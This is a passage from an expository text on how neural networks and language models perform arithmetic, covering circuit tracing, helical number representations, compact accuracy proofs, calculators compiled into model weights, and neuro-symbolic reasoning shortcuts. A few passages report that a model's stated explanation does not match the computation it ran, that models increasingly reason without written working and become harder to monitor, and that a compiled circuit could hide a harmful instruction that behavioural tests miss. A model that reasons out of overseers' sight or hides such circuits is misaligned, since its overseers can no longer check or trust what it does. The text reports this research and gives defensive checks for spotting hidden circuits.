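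The numbers inside the network are approximate, but its answers can still all be correct because only the highest score matters. If the right answer leads by 2.4, as in the five-dial sum, errors of less than 1.2 in each score cannot change which answer ranks first. When the output is itself a measurement, any error in it makes the answer less accurate. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with twelve hidden units to trace a circle, and it drew a polygon with twelve corners whose radius was off by up to 0.08.

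When a network picks the answer with the highest score, nothing guarantees in general that its errors stay smaller than that score's lead over the others. For modular addition, we can check by running the network on all 12,769 possible questions. If every answer is right, that proves the network agrees with the rule on every input it can receive, and the proof needs no trigonometry. This check is impossible for a language model, because it can receive more different inputs than any computer could run.

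### Two paths to 95

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The technique, circuit tracing, starts with a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. This second network has 30 million features in place of neurons. Few features are active at any moment, and many have a meaning that a person can recognize, such as "ends in 9". The researchers trace which features strengthen which others on the way to an answer. They then suppress some of these features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the trace predicts.

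In the trace for 36 + 59, two paths run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92".
- The other works out the last digit. A feature for a second number ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

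Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. The rough path does not have to be precise. If the model took the number ending in 5 that was nearest to its estimate, an estimate of 91 would still give 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85, which is wrong by exactly ten.

The model also uses the same table entry, for 6 and 9, in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helps the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the entry does arithmetic and isn't tied to one form of question.

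The account has large gaps. The imitation does not match the original perfectly, and the tracing uses the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. The trace of 36 + 59 shows how one model handled one kind of sum, but it does not show that the model will get the next sum right.

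### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Two other studies looked at smaller open models and reached different conclusions about whether there is an algorithm to find.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models, which got between 77 and 98 per cent right. The models' vectors for numbers follow a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line tracks the size of the number. The circle of period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the middle layers combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and the later layers read the answer from it. They argue that this is the clock method found in the modular network.

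Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then overwriting the model's vector for that number. Inserting the actual vector for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix, which needs only nine coordinates, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the standard statistical method for compressing vectors. The helix did worse than the standard method on three of five other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that numbers may have further structure that it misses.

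In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and found "a bag of heuristics". For example, given 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their small contributions add up until 158 has the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a simple rule, but they drew up the rules after looking at the neurons and counted a match when a little over 60 per cent of the examples agreed.

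Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models does not explain the disagreement. Some of it comes from describing the networks at different levels. In one account, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic, and in the other it detects one position on the circle of period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the inputs of individual neurons with helices, and Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

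Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form a single method that should work for any pair of numbers. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums right. A clean rotation would get all of them right, so the helix account does not by itself explain the nearly 2,000 errors. A collection of separate rules can easily have gaps, which could produce such errors. But both groups swapped parts of the model's activity only on problems it had answered correctly, so those experiments reveal little about the errors.

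Failing to find an algorithm is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found a dense jumble of frequencies and suggested that networks use a less intelligible method to multiply than to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from the choice of analysis. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 81 is 3⁴, and 7 is 3⁸, because 6,561 leaves a remainder of 7. Multiplying 81 by 7 therefore only requires adding the exponents, and 3¹² leaves a remainder of 2, as does the ordinary product, 567. Arranging the numbers by exponent reveals only a few clear frequencies in the network, which show that it multiplies by adding exponents on a dial.

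Follow-up work on language models has not yet covered the most capable ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) limits its arithmetic tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to numbers that fit in one token, because the other models it studies split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. The helix and heuristics studies had the same limit. None of these studies explains how a model would produce an answer that takes several tokens to write, such as the eight-digit product of 4,387 × 6,219. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as still an open problem.

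### Written steps and the steps that ran

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace for this longer conversation contained the same rough path and last-digit path as before, but no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, so its explanation need not match its method.

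The explanation is still a correct proof that 36 + 59 = 95, which is enough for a user who only wants the sum. But predicting how the model will behave on other sums, or understanding why it made a particular decision, requires knowing which calculation it ran. An engineer who believed the explanation described that calculation would look for carrying errors and might miss errors caused by a bad estimate.

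Steps that a model writes before its answer are more likely to be part of the computation than an explanation it writes afterward. Every later step can use a carried 1 once it is written down, and in a long multiplication the model may well depend on it. In the exchange about 36 + 59, the answer came first, so the explanation cannot have contributed to it. But even steps written before the answer don't always determine it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, carried on with 6 after a faulty calculator had returned 5. Anthropic's plain-language introduction to the circuit-tracing work raises the possibility that a model's written reasoning is sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion the model had already reached.

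*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models can do a growing amount of work without writing anything. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the results in the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The best model tested before it solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

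### From an explanation to a proof

Tracing and patching show how a network handles the inputs researchers try. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of understanding to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all inputs.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention layer and no MLP, and on average they were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. (Attention takes information from other tokens, with a weight for each.) Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network then copies whichever receives the most. For 5, 12, 30 and 61, practically all the attention goes to 61. For 60, 60, 60 and 61, the 61 gets 3.4 parts out of 6.4, or about 53 per cent, so the hard cases are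 those where several numbers lie just below the largest.

The proof consists of a program that calculates a figure from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument is written once and holds for any network of this design, whatever its weights, so running the program on a particular network proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The program assumes the worst possible behavior from any part of the network that the researchers' understanding doesn't cover. A mistaken explanation therefore makes the bound low but can't make it false.

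The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, and requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter one uses the fact that this kind of network mixes its inputs in a regular way. For example, the network is certain to get the input 10, 40, 61 and 25 right if it gets right every related input that contains the largest number, 61, ends in 25, and has at most one other value, either 10 or 40. The program then needs to consider at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, with a few cases for each. It loses some accuracy because it counts an input as wrong whenever the network fails on any related input.

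Still shorter programs check only pairs of numbers, and they have to treat parts of the network separately, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose two parts contribute 0 and 10 to the right answer's lead on one input, and 10 and 0 on another. The total is 10 both times, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can only use 0 + 0, which guarantees no lead at all. Gross and colleagues strengthen the guarantee somewhat by first moving whatever both parts share into one of them. The table gives the averages over their 151 networks.

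| What the program checks | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without accounting for what the parts share | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with a crude bound on a part that hardly affects the output | 2 million | 0.0003% |

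The networks and their true accuracy are the same in every row, and only the proof changes. The proof in the second row takes about four million times less work than the one in the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the bound falls quickly. In the last row it is still valid but too low to be useful, because of a component that the networks hardly use.

Understanding a network better makes it possible to prove a tighter bound without a longer proof. One of the short proofs treats the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number. The closer this was to being true of a network, the higher the bound that a proof of the same length gave. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way of grading explanations of networks, because a precise and accurate explanation yields a tight bound from a short proof, and failure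 to get one can reveal that an explanation is inaccurate.

### Why the networks in these proofs are small

The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices (tables of weights) together. Replacing their product with a simple approximation causes little error. But if a proof approximates the matrices one at a time, it has to assume that the individual errors combine in the worst possible way. This makes the allowance for error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound guarantees almost nothing. Errors in a real network mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do, and without one a proof can't use the cancellation to tighten the bound. This problem arose within a single layer, and language models have dozens of layers.

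MLPs are a second obstacle, because language models depend on them and Gross and colleagues' networks had none. Yip and colleagues made progress here by bounding the error in the area estimate. The curve that the rectangles approximate cannot rise or fall faster than a known rate, so the spacing of the neurons' angles limits how far the sum can be from the true area. The program reads this spacing from the weights without running all 59² = 3,481 additions. Its work grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is close to the minimum for any method that reads them all. However, a bound only had to show that the error was smaller than the quantity being estimated, a modest standard that falls short of proving that the network adds correctly.

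For a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, most of the explanation is also missing. If tracing accounts for a small fraction of the mechanism, a compact proof would have to assume the worst about the rest, and the bound would almost certainly be useless. Other verification methods don't need an explanation, because they prove a narrower claim, such as that small changes to one input don't change the output.

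A proof also needs a formal definition of the right answer. One line is enough to define addition or the largest of four numbers, but nobody has such a definition for the everyday questions in which a language model does arithmetic. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of how errors typically combine. That could extend the method to larger networks, but the result would be an estimate of accuracy, which could be too high.

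## A calculator built into a language model's weights

The small network that learned modular addition developed its own method, which researchers had to reconstruct afterward. Engineers can instead start with a known method and calculate weights that make a transformer carry it out, without any training. In November 2026 a researcher used this approach to build a six-digit calculator into two existing language models. The calculator itself rarely makes a mistake, and most failures occur where the rest of the model takes over from it.

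### From a program to weights

Take a transformer that reads `7 + 8 =` as four tokens. The engineer sets aside some coordinates of the residual stream as "wires", each of which holds one value of the calculation, and then chooses weights for four steps:

- The table that turns tokens into vectors puts each digit's value on a wire.
- At the equals sign, one attention head copies the value from one token back, which is 8, and another copies the value from three tokens back, which is 7.
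- An MLP layer adds the two to get z = 15 and works out the carry as ReLU(z − 9) − ReLU(z − 10), which is 6 − 5 = 1. For a sum below 10 both terms are zero, so the carry is 0.
- The last layer raises the scores of the tokens 1 and 5 in turn.

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. In 2023 Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a network that can only run that program. They built it so that interpretability researchers could test their methods on networks whose mechanism is known.

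A fixed stack of layers carries out a fixed number of steps, so running a program with loops requires repeated passes through them. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues built a looped transformer that acts as a computer with a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is not positive. Their design used nine layers per instruction, while *ALTA* (2024) needed three. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 kinds of instruction into eight layers and runs programs compiled from C.

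The AI company Percepta announced a faster design in March 2026. Its *Field Notes* (2026) describe a computer inside a transformer that executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. According to a comparison on *Loom*'s project page, the weights of Percepta's transformer contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers also run, and the transformer receives the program as input tokens.

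Such a machine constantly needs values that it wrote much earlier, and ordinary attention would compare the current token with every previous one. The essay *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* outlines Percepta's shortcut, which places memory addresses on a parabola. For example, address j can become the point (2j, −j²) and a request for address i the point (i, 1). Multiplying the coordinates in pairs and adding gives the attention score

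2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. Because the points lie on a convex curve, a search can repeatedly discard about half of them, and it finds one address among a million in roughly 20 comparisons. The lookup is exact only if the arithmetic can separate the right score from its neighbors, which are just 1 lower. For address 17 the scores are 289 and 288, and bfloat16 rounds both to 288.

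oaustegard, in *llm-as-computer*, independently rebuilt the executor to test Percepta's claim, and in that version too an attention head performs every instruction fetch and memory read. The construction therefore doesn't depend on one company's code. But as Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, points out, Percepta's transformer is a dedicated machine and not a general language model. Sah set out to put exact arithmetic into models that can also hold a conversation.

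### Extra width for the circuit

Sah started from two open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The added circuit handles addition, subtraction and multiplication of signed whole numbers with up to six digits. For multiplication, the two numbers can have at most seven digits in total, so the circuit can compute 4387 × 621, but the original language model has to handle 4387 × 6219.

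Each token's vector in these models has 2,560 numbers. Sah adds 1,140 more in Granite and 2,555 more in Qwen to serve as the circuit's wires. The host's weights and the circuit's weights do not read each other's entries. The circuit gets digits and symbols from the token table and affects the output by changing the scores of number tokens.

Clearing space within the existing 2,560 entries would avoid the extra width, but the host model uses every direction of that space. When Sah tried it on Granite, the model got 97.5 per cent of test sums right but could hardly write. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14.3 to about 1,743.

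### Normalization and division

The host and the circuit still share one operation, normalization. Before each attention or MLP block, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. This multiplies every wire by a factor λ, which depends on everything else in the vector and varies more than 250-fold. If a wire holds 12 and λ is 0.5, the next block receives 6, and a test for "at least 10" gives the wrong answer.

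Sah's remedy is a reference wire that holds 1. Normalization turns the 12 and the 1 into 12λ and λ, and their ratio is still 12. These layers have no operation for division, however, so the circuit obtains the ratio from a row of neurons. Each neuron receives the value v and the reference r, both multiplied by a scale α, and α grows by a factor of about 1.73 from one neuron to the next. With the activation function that these models use, each neuron contributes

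(v/r) · t²/(1 + eᵗ), where t = αr.

If λ grows by a factor of 1.73, each neuron has the value of t that its neighbor had before. The total over the row therefore hardly changes, and multiplying it by a known constant gives v/r. The sum of thin slices approximates a smooth integral, as in the area estimate for modular addition, and the gaps between the slices cause a relative error of less than 0.00001. When Sah replaced the row with a single scale, accuracy on sums fell to 8.3 per cent in Granite and 20.0 per cent in Qwen.

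Copying a digit from an earlier token raises the same problem, because each token has its own λ. The circuit therefore copies the reference along with the value, then takes their ratio.

The extra wires also make the host's normalized values too large, by about 20 per cent in Granite and 41 per cent in Qwen, because normalization now averages over more entries and most of the new ones are close to zero. Multiplying the host's values by √(2560/3700) in Granite and √(2560/5115) in Qwen corrects this. Without the correction, Qwen's score on a set of science questions fell from 92.7 to 38.5 per cent.

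The circuit still disturbs both models slightly. On 4,392 reasoning questions, they did about as well with it as without it. But when Sah had them continue 80 ordinary prompts, always choosing the top-scoring token, Granite produced the same 48 tokens as it did without the circuit on only 40 prompts, and Qwen on 62.

### Recognizing a sum

The circuit acts when the text contains a calculation in a fixed form, such as `4387 * 621 =`. In Granite, the first eleven layers search back from the equals sign for the start and end of each number. They distinguish a minus sign that means subtraction from one that marks a negative number. They also check for anything that rules the calculation out, such as a dollar sign, a decimal point or a second operator. The next nineteen layers do the arithmetic, and the last ten write the answer.

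If any check fails, the circuit must add nothing to the host's scores. Sah ensures this by using the way computers handle numbers too large to store. An "off" wire sets the input to the circuit's neurons to about −307. For an input of −z, the activation function gives −z/(1 + eᶻ). Because e³⁰⁷ is too large for the number format, the computer stores it as infinity, and dividing by infinity gives exactly zero.

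Sah tested 10,400 prompts outside the circuit's range, including news articles, computer code, dates and near misses such as `12.5 + 3.4 =`. The circuit stayed off for all of them. Without the checks, it wrongly switched on for 27 per cent of difficult prompts in Granite and 36 per cent in Qwen.

The circuit also stays off for some sums it could do. In `888+-25=`, the tokenizer merges the plus and minus signs into one token, which the circuit doesn't recognize. The host model then answers by itself, and the user can't tell from the output which part produced the number.

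### Results on bare sums

Sah's main test had 1,200 unseen sums with numbers of one to six digits. A second test put 50 sums mid-sentence, and the model had to answer correctly and then continue fluently. Fine-tuning here means further training on 12,800 worked examples. The external router is a program outside the model that detects sums and computes them in Python. The table gives percentages.

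| System | Granite, sums | Granite, mid-sentence | Qwen, sums | Qwen, mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7 | 26 | 47.3 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned model | 42.2 | 0 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Model with circuit | 97.1 | 98 | 99.5 | 100 |
| External Python router | 100 | – | – | – |

The fine-tuning scores for bare sums come from a separate sample, on which the models with the circuit scored 97.2 and 100 per cent. Fine-tuning might do better with more examples, but the gap is large. The router scores perfectly because Python performs the whole calculation.

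In Qwen, the circuit computed all 1,200 answers correctly, yet the model still got a few wrong. The circuit switches off after writing its last digit, and the host predicts what comes next. The host receives no signal that the number has ended, so it sometimes adds a digit. For 10 + −8, the circuit wrote 2 and the host added 0, which made 20. For −7 × −32270, the host turned the correct 225890 into 2258900. Sah traced seven wrong answers from Qwen, and all had this cause.

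Granite also sometimes adds extra digits to the circuit's answer. For 5284 + −57, the circuit wrote 5227 and the host appended 84, apparently an echo of the question, to give 522784. This happened on about 2.3 per cent of bare sums. Granite also tends to append a decimal part, and if that counts as an error, its score drops from 97.1 to 90.8 per cent. Both faults are rarer when the sum is in a sentence, because punctuation or another word is then the likely continuation. Writing a space after every answer would mark the end of the number, but Sah left it out so that a sentence could end normally with "= 42."

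### The right number in the wrong tokens

The most serious failure affected an earlier version of the Granite circuit, which wrote every answer one digit at a time. Granite's tokenizer normally groups digits, so 1245 becomes the two tokens 1 and 245, but the circuit wrote it as the four tokens 1, 2, 4 and 5. The number looks the same on the screen either way, but the host's training data rarely contained whole numbers split into single digits.

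On the first 60 problems of GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, the original Granite solved 41, or 68.33 per cent. With the one-digit circuit, it solved 22, or 36.67 per cent. It failed 19 problems that the original had solved and solved no new ones. In 18 of these 19, the circuit had computed every value correctly.

Sah went through the 19 problems one by one:

- In five, the host put decimal points between the digits. It copied 64 as 6.4, and in another problem it tried to divide "1.2.4.5" by 15.
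- In nine, it misjudged where the number began or ended. It read 80 as 8 and wrote 2 × 8 = 16, and it read 25 as 225.
- In four, it rejected a correct result. After 7 × 9 = 63 it wrote "Wait, that's too high".
- In the last one, the circuit never switched on. The numbers had dollar signs, and a small rounding difference led the host to add 204, 160 and 330 incorrectly.

The changed weights might have caused the first 18 failures, so Sah repeated two of them on the original Granite, which has no circuit. The text was the same each time, and only the way the last number was split into tokens differed. Given the tokens 1, 2, 4 and 5, the original model again produced "1.2.4.5". Given 1 and 245, it correctly divided 1245 by 15 to get 83. On 100 problems, accuracy was 36 per cent with separate digits and 73 per cent with groups of three. This is strong evidence that the tokenization caused the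 failures.

The repaired circuit determines how Granite would normally split the digits of each answer into tokens, then writes those tokens. With it, Granite answered 18 of the 19 problems correctly, and its score on the first 60 rose to 70 per cent.

Testing the circuit on its own would have missed this fault and even favored the faulty version. On bare sums, the faulty one-digit circuit scored 99.4 per cent and the repaired one 97.1, because Granite is more likely to add stray digits after tokens that look normal to it. Both versions would have met a specification that required only the right characters. The problem showed up in a test where the host had to use the answer.

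Even the repaired circuit barely improves accuracy on word problems. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, Granite's accuracy rose from 73.2 to 74.2 per cent and Qwen's from 75.6 to 76.4. Most of the remaining errors probably come from setting up the wrong calculation, which a calculator can't correct. The circuit also ignores sums written with dollar signs, which are common in school problems.

### Rounding, quantization and fast math

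Nobody can test every sum of two six-digit numbers, because there are trillions, so the assurance for arithmetic has to come from a proof about rounding errors. Sah also compiled a much smaller circuit for logical formulas such as True AND NOT False OR True. This circuit could be tested completely, and it evaluated all 576 formulas correctly in each of three prompt formats.

The critical step is the carry in multiplication. The circuit adds a column of partial products, and the total can reach 81. Its thresholds are at 9.5, 19.5 and so on, so an error below 0.5 cannot change a carry. Sah proves that the error on these totals stays below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, neighboring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart and the worst-case error is 1.43, so the proof covers only totals up to 28.

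In bfloat16, about 1 per cent of Granite's products have a wrong carry. For example, the circuit gave −9082 for −348 × 29 instead of −10092. All five such errors in the main test disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. Qwen's circuit made no such errors even in bfloat16, because it receives one digit per token and so avoids the rounding that comes with larger groups of digits.

The host sometimes responded to these mistakes. After the circuit wrote 251448 for 4262 × 59 (the correct answer is 251458), Granite continued with "251448? Let's". But it had also produced a doubtful continuation after the correct result of 7 × 9, so such responses are not a reliable way to detect errors.

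Quantization is a greater threat. It stores each weight in only 8 or 4 bits, and users of open models often do it to fit a model into less memory. An 8-bit format typically rounds each weight in a group to a multiple of one step, which is 1/127 of the group's largest weight. Any weight smaller than half a step becomes zero. In the circuit's row of neurons, each scale is 1.73 times the one before, so if they shared a group, all but the largest 11 or so would become zero. Sah measured errors of 37.4 with 8-bit weights and 81.0 with 4-bit weights, in a calculation that tolerates an error of 0.5. Quantizing only the host and keeping the circuit at 32 bits solves the problem. Qwen's circuit then still got every test sum right.

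Fast-math compilation lets a compiler replace exact arithmetic rules with quicker approximations. If the compiler approximates the exponential or the division, the off switch may no longer make the neurons return exactly zero, and the circuit can interfere with ordinary text. Sah lists this setting as unsupported. In another 16-bit format, the weight that drives the off switch is too large to store, and the calculation produces an invalid value unless an engineer limits it first.

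Sah's guarantee therefore also depends on the number format, the compiler settings and the code for the activation function. Converting a downloaded copy of the model with a standard tool can break the guarantee without changing the circuit's design, and the model will still answer fluently.

### A compiled model that writes poor stories

A circuit can exactly execute rules other than those of arithmetic. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small trained language model into a larger one, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model writes children's stories one character at a time, and the larger model hands story requests to it.

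An ordinary network would be hard to reproduce exactly because its sums depend on rounding. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained the inner model to use small whole numbers as weights and hidden neurons that output 1 if their total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. They limited the number of inputs so that every intermediate value stays between −256 and 256, where bfloat16 represents all whole numbers. The same pair of ReLU terms that gives the carry in 7 + 8 can then compute each neuron without error.

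After training, they exported the inner model as a fixed integer program and used this as the reference. The compiled version matched it in every test, including runs of 300 characters, both alone and after a conversation. The variety in the stories is also reproducible, because the circuit adds numbers from a fixed table to the scores and restarts the table every 128 characters. Adding these numbers cut the share of 16-character stretches that repeated earlier text from 64 per cent to 4 per cent.

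The stories are still bad and lose track of their characters within a few sentences. On unseen stories, the inner model's prediction error is 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for stories260K, an older model with far fewer weights. This means it typically gives the correct next character a probability of about 45 per cent, against 54 per cent for the older model. Checking the compiled version against its reference proves that the circuit runs the trained model faithfully. It cannot detect this weakness, because story quality depends on the training and the reference shares the problem.

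A learned decision also controls when the circuit runs. The host scores "yes" and "no" as answers to whether a message asks for a story. It chose correctly for 56 of 60 messages. The other four, which it wrongly sent to the story generator, were a request for a haiku, a request for a limerick, a question about the Eiffel Tower's history and a question about a story the user had read.

Restricting the inner model did greatly reduce the number of host tokens needed to run it. An earlier project, QwenPU, compiled a whole processor into a Qwen model and ran stories260K on it as a program, which took about 25,000 host tokens per character. LM² takes one token per character, but its file occupies 18.1 gigabytes, which is very large for a host with 0.8 billion weights. Chawla and Dhiman did not compare LM² with the obvious alternative, a small story model running separately on the same machine.

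### Circuit or tool call

A tool call is easier to inspect than a built-in circuit because the harness can log its request and result. The circuit leaves only digits in the text, so a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether it ran. An engineer with access to the weights can measure how much the circuit adds to each score, and a modified server could record this.

Sah's circuit is safe for ordinary text because it adds exactly zero until a particular input appears, and its active weights make up less than 0.06 per cent of the model. An attacker could use the same design to hide a harmful instruction instead of a calculator, and Sah warns that ordinary tests of a model's behavior cannot reliably detect such a circuit. Sah recommends comparing a downloaded model's dimensions with the official ones, searching its weights for blocks with no connection to the rest, and verifying the file's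 cryptographic fingerprint.

A circuit runs on every token, whereas a tool call takes time only when the model makes one. The circuit's extra width raises Granite from 3.7 to 7.2 billion weights when they are stored in the usual way, and nearly all the added weights are zeros. Sah's more efficient version skips the zeros and increases memory use from 6.8 to 7.9 gibibytes. With this version, reading a prompt of 2,048 tokens takes 130 milliseconds instead of 96, or 215 if the circuit uses the 32-bit arithmetic that the proof requires.

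The circuit can also do much less than Python. It has no division, although Sah simulated a divider that was right on all 10,000 test pairs in 32-bit arithmetic but on only 56 per cent in bfloat16. Each new host model needs its own version of the circuit. The compiler takes only seconds, but differences between models can stop the circuit from working correctly. On Google's Gemma 4, the logic circuit at first got fewer than half its answers right because some upper layers reuse stored values from lower ones and overwrote the circuit's data. Sah fixed this by moving the circuit to lower layers, but has not yet built the full calculator for Gemma.

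One advantage of the circuit is that the model doesn't have to write a call in a special format or handle a reply. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the accuracy their models lost with a calculator to that protocol, whereas Sah's host models kept their scores. The comparison is loose because the models and problems were different. A circuit also works where a model isn't allowed to run outside code, such as on an isolated network, and it doesn't interrupt the server while it processes many users' requests together.

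Both arrangements have the same two crossings, so a circuit is no better than Python at catching a wrongly written sum or a misread result. If a system is free to run Python, the external router is the better choice for plain arithmetic because it got every test sum right and needed no change to the model.

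## An image recognizer that feeds a logic program

In the earlier cases, the exact procedure received numbers as text. When the numbers arrive as pictures, a network must first identify the digits, and the exact procedure uses whatever the network outputs. The network can learn symbols with the wrong meanings, and this error can stay hidden. The logic combines the symbols correctly, and every answer is right until someone uses the same symbols for a new question.

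### Learning digits from their sums

The standard example is *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which connects neural networks to ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. In its first test, the system receives two pictures of handwritten digits and has to give the sum of the digits. A network assigns each picture a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and a one-line program does the addition. Each training example includes the two pictures and the correct sum, but not which digit each picture shows.

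*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares the system with an ordinary network trained to go straight from the two pictures to one of the 19 possible sums. The ordinary network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The paper explains that it has to deal with 100 combinations of digits, whereas the network inside DeepProbLog only has to recognize ten digits. After a small change to the program, DeepProbLog could also reuse its digit recognizer to add three-digit numbers without further training, though somewhat less accurately because one misread digit makes the sum wrong.

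Training has to pass the error in the sum back through the logic. Suppose the pictures show a 2 and a 3 and, to keep the example small, digits only run from 0 to 4. The label is 5, which the program can reach from four pairs, so

P(5) = p₁(1)p₂(4) + p₁(2)p₂(3) + p₁(3)p₂(2) + p₁(4)p₂(1),

where p₁(2) is the probability the network gives to a 2 in the first picture. The formula contains only additions and multiplications, so it is easy to calculate how fast P(5) changes with each probability. For p₁(2), the rate is p₂(3). DeepProbLog computes these rates along with P(5) and passes them to the network, and the usual training method then adjusts the weights. The logic needs no access to the weights, and the network needs no access to the rules.

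This signal can also reinforce an early mistake. Suppose the untrained network gives the first picture a probability of 0.5 for 3, 0.2 for 2 and 0.1 for each other digit. For the second picture, the probabilities of 2 and 3 are swapped. Then P(5) is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.31, and the wrong pair, 3 and 2, accounts for 81 per cent of it. With the usual output layer, training moves each digit's score in proportion to its share of P(5) minus its current probability. For the first picture, the score for 3 rises in proportion to 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31, and the score for 2 falls in proportion to 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07. Although the label and the arithmetic are both correct, this step makes the network less likely to recognize the 2 in the first picture.

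### Three readings that fit every label

Other training examples can undo such an accident only if they conflict with it. Suppose the training set contains pictures for just four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network reads each picture separately and gives all pictures of a digit the same reading. The first sum forces it to read 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read 1 as 1. If it reads 2 as some digit a, it must read 3 as 5 − a and 4 as 6 − a. All three readings must lie between 0 and 4, so a can be 2, 3 or 4.

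| The network reads 2, 3 and 4 as | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | New sum: 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1 and 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

On the new sum, the adder receives 3 and 4, or 2 and 3, or 1 and 2, and it adds each pair correctly. The error comes entirely from the learned network, and it affects the result because the network is on the inference path. A test with thousands of new pictures would miss the problem if it used only the four familiar sums.

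A single extra sum, such as 2 + 2 = 4, would have prevented it. That sum forces the network to read 2 as 2, which then determines the other digits. Ordinary digit addition includes such a double for every digit, so a network that reads pictures one at a time and gets every sum right must also read every digit correctly.

A network that processes both pictures at once can also make the mistake of swapping the two digits, since 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 are equal. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested this with all 100 combinations of digits in the training set. For each of three designs, they trained networks until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83 and 100 per cent of these had learned wrong digits. When they made the network process each picture separately, none of the networks learned wrong digits.

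### When shortcuts arise and how to count them

Marconato, Vergari and their co-authors call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. It fits the training labels as well as possible, but its concepts (the symbols that the network passes to the logic) do not match what the pictures show.

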